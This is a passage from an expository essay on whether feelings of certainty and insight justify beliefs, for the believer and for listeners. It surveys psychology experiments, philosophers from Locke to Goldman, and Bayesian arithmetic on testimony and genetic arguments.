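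In these experiments, the feeling was about the answer that produced it, but *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can spread to something else. The 300 participants read statements that each contained an anagram, such as the claim that "eeebyoshn" kill more people each year than all poisonous snakes combined. According to *Eureka moments have a "dark side"* (Warren, 2019), half of the 26 statements were false. Participants had 20 seconds to solve each anagram before they saw the answer, then reported whether they had experienced an "Aha!" moment and rated how true the statement was.

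Participants solved about 60% of the anagrams, and they rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram. This happened with both true and false statements. The effect was strongest when they reported an "Aha!" moment (*d* = 0.63). Unscrambling "honeybees" is no evidence about how many people bees kill, but participants seem to have taken their satisfaction at finding the word as a sign that the whole sentence was true.

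In 2022 the same team moved from facts to claims that are hard to check, such as "It is useless to pursue justice". They recruited two samples of 1,500 Americans each. Some participants read 15 complete claims and rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). The rest saw each claim without its last word, as in "Free will is a powerful ____", and had 15 seconds to unscramble the missing word before rating the claim. Among those who did anagrams, claims that came with an "Aha!" moment had an average rating of 7.21 in the first sample and 7.34 in the second, compared with 6.35 and 6.52 for other claims. Both effects were small (*d* = 0.23 and 0.25).

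Participants who did anagrams also rated the claims higher overall than those who only read the claims. This comparison is less reliable because most of the people excluded from the analysis were in the anagram group. Laukkonen and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none or all of the anagrams, or who reported an "Aha!" on none or all of them. After these exclusions, the first sample had 443 people who did anagrams and 807 who only read the claims.

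The team ran another experiment, with 1,564 recruits, to deal with this problem and test the timing. They provided hints to make the anagrams easier, but after exclusions they still analyzed only 676 people. One group unscrambled the missing word with the claim in front of them, as before, and rated the claims 6.94 on average. Another group solved the anagram before seeing the claim, waited ten seconds, and then gave an average rating of 5.98 (*d* = 0.50). Two comparison groups gave about the same ratings. One rated all the claims before doing any anagrams, and the other rated each claim and then unscrambled a word from a different one. After the delay, an "Aha!" moment made almost no difference to the ratings (*d* = 0.03).

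These results suggest that the feeling makes whatever a person is thinking about at that moment more convincing. But the researchers couldn't control who had an "Aha!" moment, so there is another possible explanation. Someone who already thought free will was an illusion might have found the missing word more easily and suddenly than someone who didn't. This would also explain why the link disappeared in the delay group, who had no claim to help them with the anagram. The most believable claims didn't produce more "Aha!" moments than the least believable ones, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. However, people differ in which claims they find believable, and each person might still have had more "Aha!" moments with the claims they already believed. There is fairly good evidence that working out the last word makes a claim more convincing, but it is less clear how much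 of this effect is due to the "Aha!" feeling itself.

### Whether people know why they are sure

A participant who knew that an anagram was making a claim seem truer could correct for the effect. Laukkonen and colleagues note that people often fail to identify the real causes of their feelings and actions, citing two well-known lines of research.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right most often (40%) and the pair on the far left least often (12%). They gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. None of them mentioned position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their judgments from general ideas about what would be a plausible reason,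 much as an onlooker would, rather than observing those causes.

Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an experiment on insight that Norman Maier had published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it swinging, and many of them soon found the answer. Most didn't mention his hint when they explained how they had done it. One, a psychology professor, said that the solution had arrived complete, together with an image of monkeys swinging through trees. Kekulé may likewise have been sincere about the snakes but mistaken about what gave him the idea.

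Critics soon challenged the general conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that many of the effects appeared only in comparisons between groups, which no participant could have seen. Ben Newell and David Shanks question the stockings result in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). The shoppers probably looked at the pairs in order and compared each with the one before, so position may have affected their choice only by affecting those comparisons. If so, a shopper who said that the last pair seemed better made was reporting her actual reason, and the researchers had asked her about a less direct cause, the pair's position.

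Choice blindness experiments avoid some of these objections, because the experimenter knows what each person chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced the method in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. Otherwise they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

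This shows that people can invent a reason after a switch, but it doesn't show that they had no access to their reason before it. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), but for some choices an interviewer first helped the participant recall in detail how she had made up her mind. Participants detected 80% of the switches with this help and about 20% without it.

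The criticisms make it hard to believe that people never know their own reasons. A juror who convicts because of fingerprints can probably say so. But she is much less likely to notice a slight influence that she has no reason to suspect, and the anagrams were influences of that kind. Turri's Miss Not might also fail to notice what influenced her. She had good evidence of Mansour's guilt, but she believed he was guilty because he looked suspicious. She might sincerely say that the fingerprints had convinced her, and feel as sure as Miss Knowit.

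### How the value of the feeling depends on the task

Most research on insight uses puzzles with one right answer, but many ideas that excite people aren't answers to puzzles. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists had recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. The participants noted whether each idea had come with an "Aha!" moment and rated its creativity on a seven-point scale. Six months later they rated the same ideas again.

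| Ideas | Average rating at first | Average rating after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with "Aha!" | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with "Aha!" | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Over six months, the writers came to value their "Aha!" ideas less, while the physicists came to value theirs more. The writers at first rated these ideas 1.12 points above their other ideas, but six months later the gap was only 0.26. The physicists' gap shrank much less, from 0.82 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues think this is because physicists usually work on problems with a definite solution, so they can compare a new idea with what they already know. Writers have no comparable standard, and the pleasure of having an idea may lead them to overrate it.

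This could be partly because very high ratings tend to fall when people are asked again, and low ones tend to rise. The only ideas whose average rating fell had started above 5, and all the others started below 4 and rose. The physicists' "Aha!" ideas and the writers' ordinary ideas started at almost the same level and rose by similar amounts. People also rated their own ideas, so the ratings don't show how good the ideas were.

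The team's second study is more convincing because it used outside standards. A hundred people solved 30 remote associates problems and thought up unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each response, they rated the strength of any insight. Two judges who didn't know these ratings scored how creative the uses were.

On the word problems, stronger insights were much more likely to be correct. The average correlation within each person was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the unusual uses, the correlation between the strength of the insight and the judges' scores was only 0.16. With each extra point of insight, out of ten, people rated their own ideas 0.27 points higher on a five-point scale, but the judges rated them only 0.08 points higher. So ideas that came with a stronger feeling of insight did tend to be somewhat better, but people overestimated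 how much better they were. Creativity scores are less exact than a count of right answers, which would weaken the correlation, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

Felt certainty is therefore evidence, at least for the person who has it. How strong the evidence is depends on the task and the setting, including how many of the answers that come to mind are right and whether anything in the situation is misleading. Someone who has an "Aha!" moment over a remote associates problem has a decent reason to give that answer. The feeling that a claim about free will is true is much weaker evidence, because nobody can check such claims against known answers, so nobody knows how often the feeling is right.

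## Why one person's certainty does not justify a claim to others

People who feel certain of something often expect others to accept it. Philosophers have made two objections to this. The stronger is that an experience, including the feeling of certainty, justifies nothing, even for the person who has it. The weaker is that any justification the experience gives her doesn't fully transfer to the people she tells. One can accept the weaker objection and reject the stronger one.

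### Whether an experience can justify a belief

Popper argued that a person's conviction, however strong, gives scientists no reason to accept a statement, because a scientific statement must be one that anybody can test. Even if he were so convinced of a statement that every doubt seemed absurd, other people who investigated his conviction would be testing a psychological hypothesis about him, not the statement itself. He thought everyone already accepts this in logic, where nobody would defend a step in a proof by reporting how convinced they felt when they checked it.

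Popper held the same view of perception, and he argued for it from a problem that he found in the work of Jakob Friedrich Fries, an early nineteenth-century German philosopher. Suppose we demand a reason for every statement. The reasons are statements too, so they also need reasons. There seem to be only three ways to continue:

1. **Dogma:** stop at some statement and accept it without a reason.
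2. **Endless regress:** go on giving reasons forever.
3. **Appeal to perception:** stop at a statement that rests on an experience and not on another statement.

According to Popper, Fries chose perception, as did nearly everyone else who tried to explain our knowledge of the world. Popper objected that even the simplest report goes beyond what anyone experiences. If I say "Here is a glass of water", I imply that the vessel will behave as glass does and the liquid as water does, and no single experience could show all that.

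Popper's own solution relies on what he called basic statements, which report that something observable is at a particular place and time. For example, a report of a perpetual motion machine in a certain laboratory would contradict the law of the conservation of energy. Scientists test theories against basic statements, so they must accept some, and they decide to stop testing at ones that are easy to check and that observers agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his view that experiences can motivate this decision, but that a basic statement cannot be justified by them, "no more than by thumping the ...". He compared the decision to a jury's verdict, which a court treats as fact although it may be false and a higher court may overturn it. Popper admitted that accepting a basic statement is a little like accepting a dogma, but he thought it harmless because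 anyone with doubts can test the statement further.

Popper may have been unfair to Fries. In *Sir Karl Popper (1902-1994)*, published in The Proceedings of the Friesian School, Kelley Ross argues that Fries never meant to justify statements by a feeling of certainty. On Ross's reading, a statement about a table is justified by the table itself, which we are directly aware of and can show to other people. This fits how people settle such disputes, but it leaves open how someone can tell that she is aware of a table and not hallucinating one.

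Popper's account has a more serious difficulty. Suppose two chemists have to decide whether a liquid has turned blue, and one looks at it while the other tosses a coin. If looking gives no reason to accept "The liquid is blue", it is hard to say what is wrong with tossing the coin. Popper could reply that other people can test the coin-tosser's statement. But they would test it by looking, and on his view their experiences would also only motivate them to accept or reject the statement, not justify their decision.

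Some of Popper's followers accept that experience justifies nothing. Miller, in *The Objectives of Science*, describes our knowledge as "unsupported conjectures" and holds that experience can teach us only that some of them are false. Alan Musgrave, once Popper's research assistant, instead distinguishes a reason for a statement from a reason for believing it. Seeing the liquid turn blue can make it reasonable to believe that the liquid is blue, even though the experience isn't a premise from which this follows. Musgrave's distinction seems a clear improvement, but justification is what makes a belief reasonable, so accepting the distinction amounts to giving up the claim that experience justifies nothing.

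The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had a different argument against relying on bare experience. Many philosophers of the early twentieth century thought that our knowledge of the world rests on an awareness of sense data, such as a red patch in one's field of view. In 1956 Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, argued that they were committed to three claims that can't all be true:

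- Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that the patch is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense a red patch.
- People do have to learn how to know that something is red, because they have to learn to classify things.

A newborn baby can sense colors without any training. If sensing red were a way of knowing that something is red, the baby would know this without having learned to classify anything. The simplest way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that sensing is a kind of knowing. Sellars called the broader mistake the Myth of the Given. One form of it is the belief that some observations count as knowledge without depending on any other knowledge, and support everything else we know about the world.

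Sellars thought that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it as one might describe a headache. Brandom, in *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes*, illustrates this with a parrot trained to make the noise "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a human observer, but it hasn't claimed anything, because it doesn't treat "red" as implying "colored" or as ruling out "green".

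A premise has to be true or false, so a sensation can't serve as one, and neither can a feeling of certainty. The statement "I feel certain that benzene is a ring" is true or false, so Kekulé could have used it as a premise. But it would have supported his claim that benzene is a ring only together with another premise, that feelings like his tend to accompany true beliefs.

Sellars still thought that people can know things by observation. On his account, when Jones says "This is green", his words express knowledge if he meets two conditions. He must be reliable, so that one could infer from his saying it that something green is there, and he must know that he is reliable. This seems to lead to a regress, because Jones must have learned that he is reliable from earlier observations, and those would have required him to know it already. Sellars replied that Jones only needs to remember now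 that various things were green on those occasions, and needn't have known it at the time. That stops the regress, but requiring people to know that they are reliable still looks too strict. A three-year-old who says that a leaf is green seems to know that it is, though she has probably never considered her own reliability.

### Two replies on behalf of experience

McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, agrees that a bare sensation can't justify anything, but he denies that perceptual experience is just bare sensation. When a tie looks green to a shopper, her experience already contains the thought that the tie is green, so the experience can be a reason for her to believe that it is. McDowell takes this to be Sellars's view, while Brandom reads Sellars as holding that experience can cause beliefs but not justify them.

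They disagree about whether all justification is inference. If it is, the shopper would have to reason that she is inclined to call the tie green, that she is usually right about such things, and that the tie is therefore green. Nobody looking at a tie does this, and if she did, she would no longer be simply observing its color. McDowell thinks she can instead defend her claim by saying "This is a good light for telling colors" or "I can tell a green thing when I see one". These remarks support her claim, but she didn't infer the color from them.

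This is a believable account of how people defend what they see, but it gives much less help to someone who relies on a vision or a flash of insight. Kekulé's dream, as he told it, also had content, since it presented atoms forming a ring. Having content means an experience could be a reason, but doesn't make it a good one. McDowell's shopper also has an ability that she knows about, whereas Kekulé couldn't have said that he could tell a molecule's structure by dreaming of it.

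The American philosopher Michael Huemer defends a less demanding view of justification, called phenomenal conservatism. As he explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it unless she has a "defeater", meaning a reason for doubt. Some defeaters are evidence that the claim is false, as when a stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. Others are evidence that the appearance is unreliable, as when someone learns that a red-looking object is under red lights.

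Huemer doesn't extend this to every strong conviction. A man who is sure of life after death only because he wants it to be true has a belief but not a seeming. If believing something gave it support, a person whose evidence was slightly too weak could make her belief justified just by adopting it. Huemer thinks he avoids this problem by separating seemings from beliefs. Hanna (2011), in *Against Phenomenal Conservatism*, argues that this doesn't fully solve it, because a belief can sometimes make its own content seem true.

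Huemer's most ambitious argument is that anyone who denies his principle defeats herself. It has three steps:

1. Every belief that is a serious candidate for being justified rests in the end on how things seem.
2. A belief is justified only if what it rests on is a source of justification.
3. So if seemings are not a source of justification, no belief is justified, including the belief that they are not.

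Laurence BonJour replied that the critic needs only that *some* seemings justify beliefs. He appears to be right, since a critic could trust perception and arithmetic, distrust flashes of religious insight, and base her criticism on the kinds of seemings she trusts.

Other critics complain that the principle justifies too much. Peter Markie imagines a man with a brain malfunction that makes a walnut tree seem to him to have been planted on April 24, 1914. Huemer accepts that the man would have some justification if he had no reason for doubt, but adds that any normal person would have reason to doubt, since people can't tell a tree's planting date by looking. In Susanna Siegel's example, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and the belief makes his face look angry to her. On Huemer's principle, this look gives her some justification for the belief that produced it, as long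 as she doesn't notice the influence, which many people find hard to accept. Defenders answer that Jill is irrational but her belief is not, or that she has justification but lacks something else that knowledge requires.

Phenomenal conservatism probably gives odd experiences too much weight, but even a more selective version would let perception justify beliefs, so the sweeping objection looks too strong. The modest objection still stands, because on Huemer's principle a seeming gives justification to the person who has it. Someone who looks at the same tree without that impression learns only that somebody else had it.

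### Inspiration, mystical states and "I know"

John Locke wrote about people in this position in "Of Enthusiasm", a chapter he added to the fourth edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1700. "Enthusiasm" then meant the conviction of being directly inspired by God. Anstey argues in *Locke, the Quakers and Enthusiasm* that Locke chiefly had the Quakers in mind. In the same edition, Locke added a chapter on how chance associations between ideas make people cling to their opinions. In *Locke on Enthusiasm*, Boespflug and Pasnau read both chapters as attempts to explain how people go so badly wrong.

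Locke granted that whatever God reveals is true, but someone who claims a revelation still has to show that it came from God. Locke thought such people could offer only the strength of their conviction. They believe the claim firmly because it is a revelation, and take it to be a revelation because they believe it firmly. As Locke put it, they are "sure, because they are sure". If strength of conviction proved that a claim came from God, people with opposite convictions could both prove that God inspired them. Locke pointed out that Saint Paul had been confident he was doing right when he persecuted Christians.

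Locke accepted that inspiration was possible, but he thought it needed some sign besides the feeling of certainty. He noted that Moses saw a bush that burned without being consumed, and still received further signs before he went to Egypt. Locke thought a lover of truth would not hold any proposition more confidently than the evidence for it allows, and that a strong feeling was not evidence, even for the enthusiast who had it.

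William James was more generous to the person who has the experience. *William James on Mystical Experience* (Sanderson, 2024) explains that he wanted to know both what mystical experiences have in common and whether they justify the beliefs people base on them. Among the common features he identified are that they seem to be states of knowledge and that nobody can adequately put them into words. He concluded that well-developed mystical states usually are, and have a right to be, "absolutely authoritative over the individuals to whom they come", but that nobody else has a duty to accept uncritically what the mystic reports.

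James gave two reasons for the mystic's right to believe. The first is that we can't change his mind by argument, or even by putting him in a prison or a madhouse. This shows how firmly the mystic believes, but not whether he is entitled to. In the terms Kant borrowed from lawyers, James offered an answer to the question of fact as an answer to the question of right. His second reason is better. He said that our ordinary beliefs also rest on direct experience, that of our senses, and that mystical experiences are just as direct for those who have them. This resembles Huemer's principle, but that principle allows for defeaters, and James's word "absolutely" doesn't. James himself supplied a defeater. He reported that people who inhale nitrous oxide seem to see deep truths, but that any words they remember afterwards turn out to be nonsense.

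James also considered whether the agreement among mystics should persuade everyone else. He called that argument essentially an appeal to numbers, with no logical force, and then admitted that he had exaggerated the agreement. Some Hindu mystics hold that everything is one, while others hold that souls and matter are separate. He added that some people with delusions have similar experiences, with the same sense of enormous importance, but full of dread.

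The English philosopher G. E. Moore listed things he said he knew with certainty, such as that the earth had existed for many years before he was born. In the notes published as *On Certainty* (1969), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that "I know" seems to describe a state that guarantees the truth of what one knows. If Moore does know something, it must be true. But when he *says* that he knows it, he shows at most that he believes he knows it, however honest he is. Wittgenstein added that people forget the expression "I thought I knew". He remarked that a witness in court who merely gives his assurance that he knows something will convince nobody, because someone has to show that he was in a position to know it.

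Wittgenstein didn't think Moore was wrong about the age of the earth. He thought that such beliefs stay fixed while we question others, much as a hinge stays in place while a door turns. Everyone else was already as sure as Moore, so his assurance added nothing.

Wittgenstein was right that another person's sincere "I know it is so" does not prove that it is so. But such a statement can make the claim more probable, and one can work out by how much.

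### What a report of certainty passes on

Suppose that only 1% of claims of some kind are true, and that a person who considers one feels certain of it 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. With these made-up figures, feeling certain is some evidence that the claim is true, as the experiments on insight suggest it often is.

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 claims are true, and that a person feels certain of 60 of the true claims and 1,980 of the 9,900 false ones. About 3% of the 2,040 claims she feels certain of are true. If she tells a listener that she is certain of one of them, and he is sure that she is honest, he should raise his probability for that claim from 1% to about 3%, which means it is still very probably false.

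The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × (rate of certainty when true ÷ rate when false)

The odds start at 1 to 99. The rates are 60% and 20%, so each independent report multiplies the odds by three. Two reports bring them to 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8%.

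| What the listener learns | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| One person is certain | 2.9% |
| Two people are certain, independently | 8.3% |
| Two people are certain, and the second is only repeating the first | 2.9% |
| One person is certain and another, independently, is not | 1.5% |
| Five people are certain, independently | 71% |

Here, two people are "independently" certain if, among true claims, knowing that one feels certain doesn't change the chance that the other does, and the same holds among false claims. If the second person is certain only because the first one told her, and would have been certain whether or not the claim was true, her report doesn't change the odds that it is true. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein compared a similar mistake to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that the news in it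 is true.

Two reports can also have the same cause without either person copying the other. Two students who study the same misleading word list may both feel sure that an anagram spells "gardener". Two monks who have read the same scriptures and kept the same fasts may have similar visions. The second report then adds less evidence than it appears to, and adds none if the shared influence would have produced both reports whether or not they were true. A shared cause is harmless when it is the fact being reported. If two strangers say that a bridge has collapsed because they both saw it collapse, their agreement is excellent evidence.

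People who consider the claim and don't feel certain also provide evidence. With these figures, each such person halves the odds that the claim is true, because this happens in 40% of true cases and 80% of false ones. Suppose a preacher asks a large congregation whether God has told them something, and only those who feel certain stand up. A visitor who counts them and ignores everyone still sitting will greatly overestimate the evidence for the claim.

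So far the listener has been sure that the speaker is honest. Suppose instead that a fifth of people say they are certain regardless of how they feel. He will then hear "I'm certain" for 68% of true claims and 36% of false ones, and one report raises the probability that the claim is true only to about 1.9%. Her certainty supports the claim less for him than for her, because he knows only what she says she feels.

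But these figures also count against James. If the speaker knows the rates, she should put the claim at about 3% too, however certain she feels, because the same experience so often accompanies false claims. The speaker and listener can still reasonably differ when they have different information. A speaker who doesn't know that the feeling is so often wrong may be reasonable in trusting it, while a listener who knows this would not be reasonable in trusting her report.

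A listener can also have better grounds for believing a claim than the person who makes it. McDowell describes Brandom's view that an observer can have knowledge without regarding herself as reliable, as long as someone else is in a position to treat her as reliable. For example, a woman might sort real banknotes from forgeries by touch and think she is guessing. If a bank has tested her and found her right 99% of the time, the manager has a better reason to believe her verdicts than she does.

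People can share their reasons more completely than their feelings. Yitang Zhang's early confidence in his idea about prime numbers gave other mathematicians a hint that it might work. Once he had a proof, they could check each step and have the same grounds for believing the theorem that he had.

### Why people trust ordinary reports

This argument may seem to rule out too much, because people rightly believe most of what others say they have seen. If a friend calls to say it is raining where she is, nobody answers that this is only her experience.

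The arithmetic can account for this. Suppose it rains 20% of the time where she lives, and she reports rain 98% of the time when it is raining and 1% of the time when it isn't. Her report then raises the probability of rain from 20% to about 96%. She may be no more sincere than a mystic, but rain is common to begin with, and people very rarely report it when there isn't any. This raises the question of how the listener could know these rates, or whether he needs to.

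The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that we need evidence to trust what other people tell us. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he wrote that we trust testimony because we have observed that facts usually agree with what witnesses report. On this view, trusting a friend is like trusting a barometer. A report of something that has rarely or never happened needs a correspondingly better witness.

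But hardly anyone has collected this evidence. C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that no individual has checked more than a tiny share of the reports she accepts. When she does check one, she often relies on other reports, such as a map, a calendar or a dictionary. If Hume's evidence includes what other people have observed, it depends on testimony, so it can't justify trusting testimony in the first place.

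Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) defends a more limited version of Hume's view. She held that a listener has to assess whether a particular speaker is likely to be sincere and competent on the subject, but doesn't have to show that testimony in general is reliable. Adults make such assessments constantly, often without noticing. They know that almost anyone can recognize rain, and they know what a nervous or evasive speaker sounds like. But much of that knowledge also came from other people, so Fricker's version reduces the difficulty with Hume's view but doesn't remove it.

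Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people trust others before experience gives them reason to. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he argued that if people learned trust from experience, small children would be the most sceptical and would grow more trusting with age. Instead, they start by believing almost everything and learn caution later. Reid was probably right about children, but this explains how trust begins, not whether it is justified. Tyler Burge argued that it is in *Content Preservation* (1993). He reasoned that a message that makes sense appears to come from a rational source, and rational sources generally aim at truth, so a person is entitled to accept what she is told unless she has a stronger reason not to. Like Huemer's principle, this makes trust the default but allows for defeaters.

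Burge's view fits how people behave, and it explains how a child can learn enough to start checking anything. It is less convincing about liars, who are also rational but don't aim to tell the truth. Hume's view seems better suited to adults judging an unfamiliar source, since they can usually find out something about its record. One can combine the two views by letting children begin with trust and expecting adults to correct it as they gather evidence about different speakers and subjects. Sellars similarly thought that empirical knowledge as a whole is rational because it corrects itself and can "put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once".

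The views differ about the child, but they largely agree about the mystic. Hume would ask for a record of mystical reports that turned out to be true, but reports of experiences that words can't adequately express are very hard to check. Burge would begin by trusting the mystic, but a listener who has heard contradictory messages from other mystics has a reason for doubt that doesn't normally arise when a friend reports rain. A mystic can give others more reason to believe him by predicting something they can observe. In the Book of Judges, which Locke cites, Gideon asks God to leave a fleece wet with dew and the ground around it dry. When this happens, he asks for the reverse the next night.

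## When the origin of a belief does bear on its justification

A friend's report that it is raining is good evidence because of who she is and how she knows. If the listener then drives over and gets wet, he no longer needs her report, so its source hardly matters to him anymore.

Probability gives a test for telling such situations apart. Let H be the claim, E the evidence that the people discussing it already share, and O a fact about where the claim came from. P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The origin bears on the claim only if adding it changes that probability:

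P(H | E, O) ≠ P(H | E)

The origin of a belief is evidence for or against it when the belief would be more likely to arise that way if it were true than if it were false, or the reverse. The bigger the difference, the stronger the evidence. If there is no difference, the origin gives no reason to believe or doubt the claim.

Whether a belief's origin bears on its justification depends on what E contains. In the Blog of the APA post about Nazi smoking bans, Maarten Boudry imagines a friend who says that the CIA is tapping his phone. Learning that the friend suffers from persecutory delusions should make his claim much less credible, because his word was the only evidence for it. If a technician had found a transmitter inside the phone, the diagnosis would matter far less. At the other extreme is Boudry's example of someone who was drunk when he came to believe that there is no largest prime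 number, since anyone who has the proof can ignore the drunkenness.

### How evidence screens off a source

One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, learning the second doesn't change the probability of a claim. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a garden sprinkler that is on for 10% of the night. While it is on, there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night shouldn't change her estimate, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

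Yudkowsky thinks arguments screen off authority in the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and good arguments tend to convince experts, so an expert's belief is a sign that such arguments exist. Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener might reasonably give the geologist's a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. But if both then present equally good technical arguments, with references that hold up, the geologist has at best a small advantage.

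We can calculate how quickly that advantage shrinks. Suppose 70% of a mathematician's conjectures are true, compared with 5% of those a computer generates at random. The odds that a conjecture is true are then 70 to 30 if it is the mathematician's and 5 to 95 if it is the computer's. Further evidence multiplies these odds, as reports of certainty did, and the factor is the same for both conjectures.

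| Further evidence | Mathematician's conjecture | Random conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 5% |
| Evidence 10 times likelier if the conjecture is true | 96% | 34% |
| A checked proof, 10,000 times likelier if the conjecture is true | 99.996% | 99.8% |

The factors are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. With a checked proof, both conjectures are close to certain, and the small gap that remains reflects the chance that the checkers missed a mistake. If they could not make mistakes, both figures would be 100% and the proof would screen off the source completely. With the moderate evidence in the middle row, the source still determines whether a conjecture is almost certainly true or probably false.

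Yudkowsky accepts that a speaker's authority still carries some weight after the listener has heard her arguments. A leading expert is more likely to know of any evidence against a claim, and hearing her arguments for it doesn't tell the listener what counterevidence a less informed speaker would have missed. The listener also has to be able to follow the arguments, since otherwise they are "just impressive noises". One reader commented on the essay that people often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. So a person who knows little about a subject often has to keep relying on the source even after hearing the arguments, because she can't tell a good technical argument from a bad one that sounds like it.

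### Sound arguments from origin

Klement describes several forms of argument that start from how a belief arose and draw a reasonable conclusion about whether it is true. The simplest starts from the premise that the cat's being on the mat helped cause someone to believe it was there, and concludes that her belief is true. The argument is valid but not very useful, because nobody could establish that the cat's being on the mat helped cause the belief without already knowing where the cat was.

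A more useful argument from a belief's origin relies on the reliability of the process that produced it. If a person with good eyesight looked at the mat in daylight from a few feet away, her belief that the cat is on it is probably true, because beliefs that people form this way almost always are. Someone else can know how she formed the belief without having seen the cat.

It is harder to argue from a belief's origin that the belief is *false*. Klement's example is a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. It is unreliable, but it is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from one gives no reason to think the belief is false. There would be a reason if the belief came from a process that is wrong more often than right, such as a teenager believing the opposite of whatever his parents believe. Klement thinks such processes are rare.

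These exceptions may be more common than the eight-ball example suggests. If we discover that a belief came from a random process, the claim is still as probable as the other evidence makes it, but for many claims that is not very probable. Someone who guesses the day a tree was planted will almost certainly be wrong, because there are thousands of possible days. Klement allows for this when he counts trusting an astrologer's very detailed prediction among the exceptions. In these cases, learning the origin removes the only evidence for the claim without providing evidence against it.

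All these arguments require knowing how a belief arose, and people often don't know this even about their own beliefs. Klement is most interested in arguments that fill the gap with a hypothesis:

1. A person believes p.
2. The best explanation is that a reliable process led her to believe it.
3. So p is probably true.

He calls this self-referential abduction, because it uses the existence of a belief as evidence for that belief. Writing in 2002, he imagines being sure that Athens would host the 2004 Olympics without remembering how he learned it. He knows that he doesn't usually form beliefs about such things by guessing. The best explanation for his belief is that he read it in a newspaper or got it from another reliable source, so he can be fairly confident it is true.

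Klement's other everyday example is a mathematician who has finished an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wonders whether she has really proved it. The proof contains nothing about her, but her reassurance depends on her record of recognizing valid proofs. If somebody points out that she finished it under great stress or pressure to publish, her confidence should fall, even though the proof hasn't changed. This fits the test because her evidence is that the proof looks valid to her, and the strength of that evidence depends on the conditions in which she judged it.

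An argument of this kind fails if there is a better explanation of the belief. Suppose someone reminds Klement that he had bet on Athens and badly wanted it to win. This reply doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because Klement's own argument relied on the belief's origin. The reply removes his reason for thinking that the Games will be in Athens, but it doesn't show that they will be somewhere else, so he would need to look it up.

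Self-referential abduction is only as reliable as people's independent knowledge of how such beliefs arise. The Olympics example works because Klement has checked many of his other beliefs about public events against newspapers and calendars. Where nobody has been able to make such checks, it is hard to show that a belief's truth best explains why someone holds it without assuming that the belief is true, as Klement partly concedes.

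People who sharply separate discovery from justification can accept nearly all of this. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, describes Siegel's view that a belief's causal history counts towards its justification only when somebody has shown, by ordinary standards of evidence, that it is relevant. Ward also gives Larry Wright's example of a driver who believes her car needs servicing because it is making a clunking noise. The noise causes her belief and is also a good reason for it, but it is a good reason because of what is known about cars.

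### Whether justification depends on a belief's history

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman made a stronger claim, that a belief's history is what makes it justified. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), he reached this view by asking why theories that ignored the causes of belief failed. On one such theory, a belief is justified if it could not be false. Any belief in a mathematical truth meets this condition. But suppose Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. His belief is not justified, even though it could not be false.

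Goldman thought the fault lay in what had caused the belief. He compared processes that don't justify beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, with ones that do, such as perception, memory and good reasoning. He found that only the processes in the second group mostly lead to true beliefs. This reliability comes in degrees, which would explain why justification does too. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, and beliefs based on distant glimpses are wrong more often.

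Reasoning and memory need a separate standard, because even excellent reasoning can lead to false beliefs if its premises are false. Goldman required only that such processes usually produce true beliefs when they start from true beliefs, and that the beliefs they start from be justified. Those beliefs have their own causes, so whether a belief is justified depends on its whole history. He contrasted this view with theories on which justification depends only on the believer's present state.

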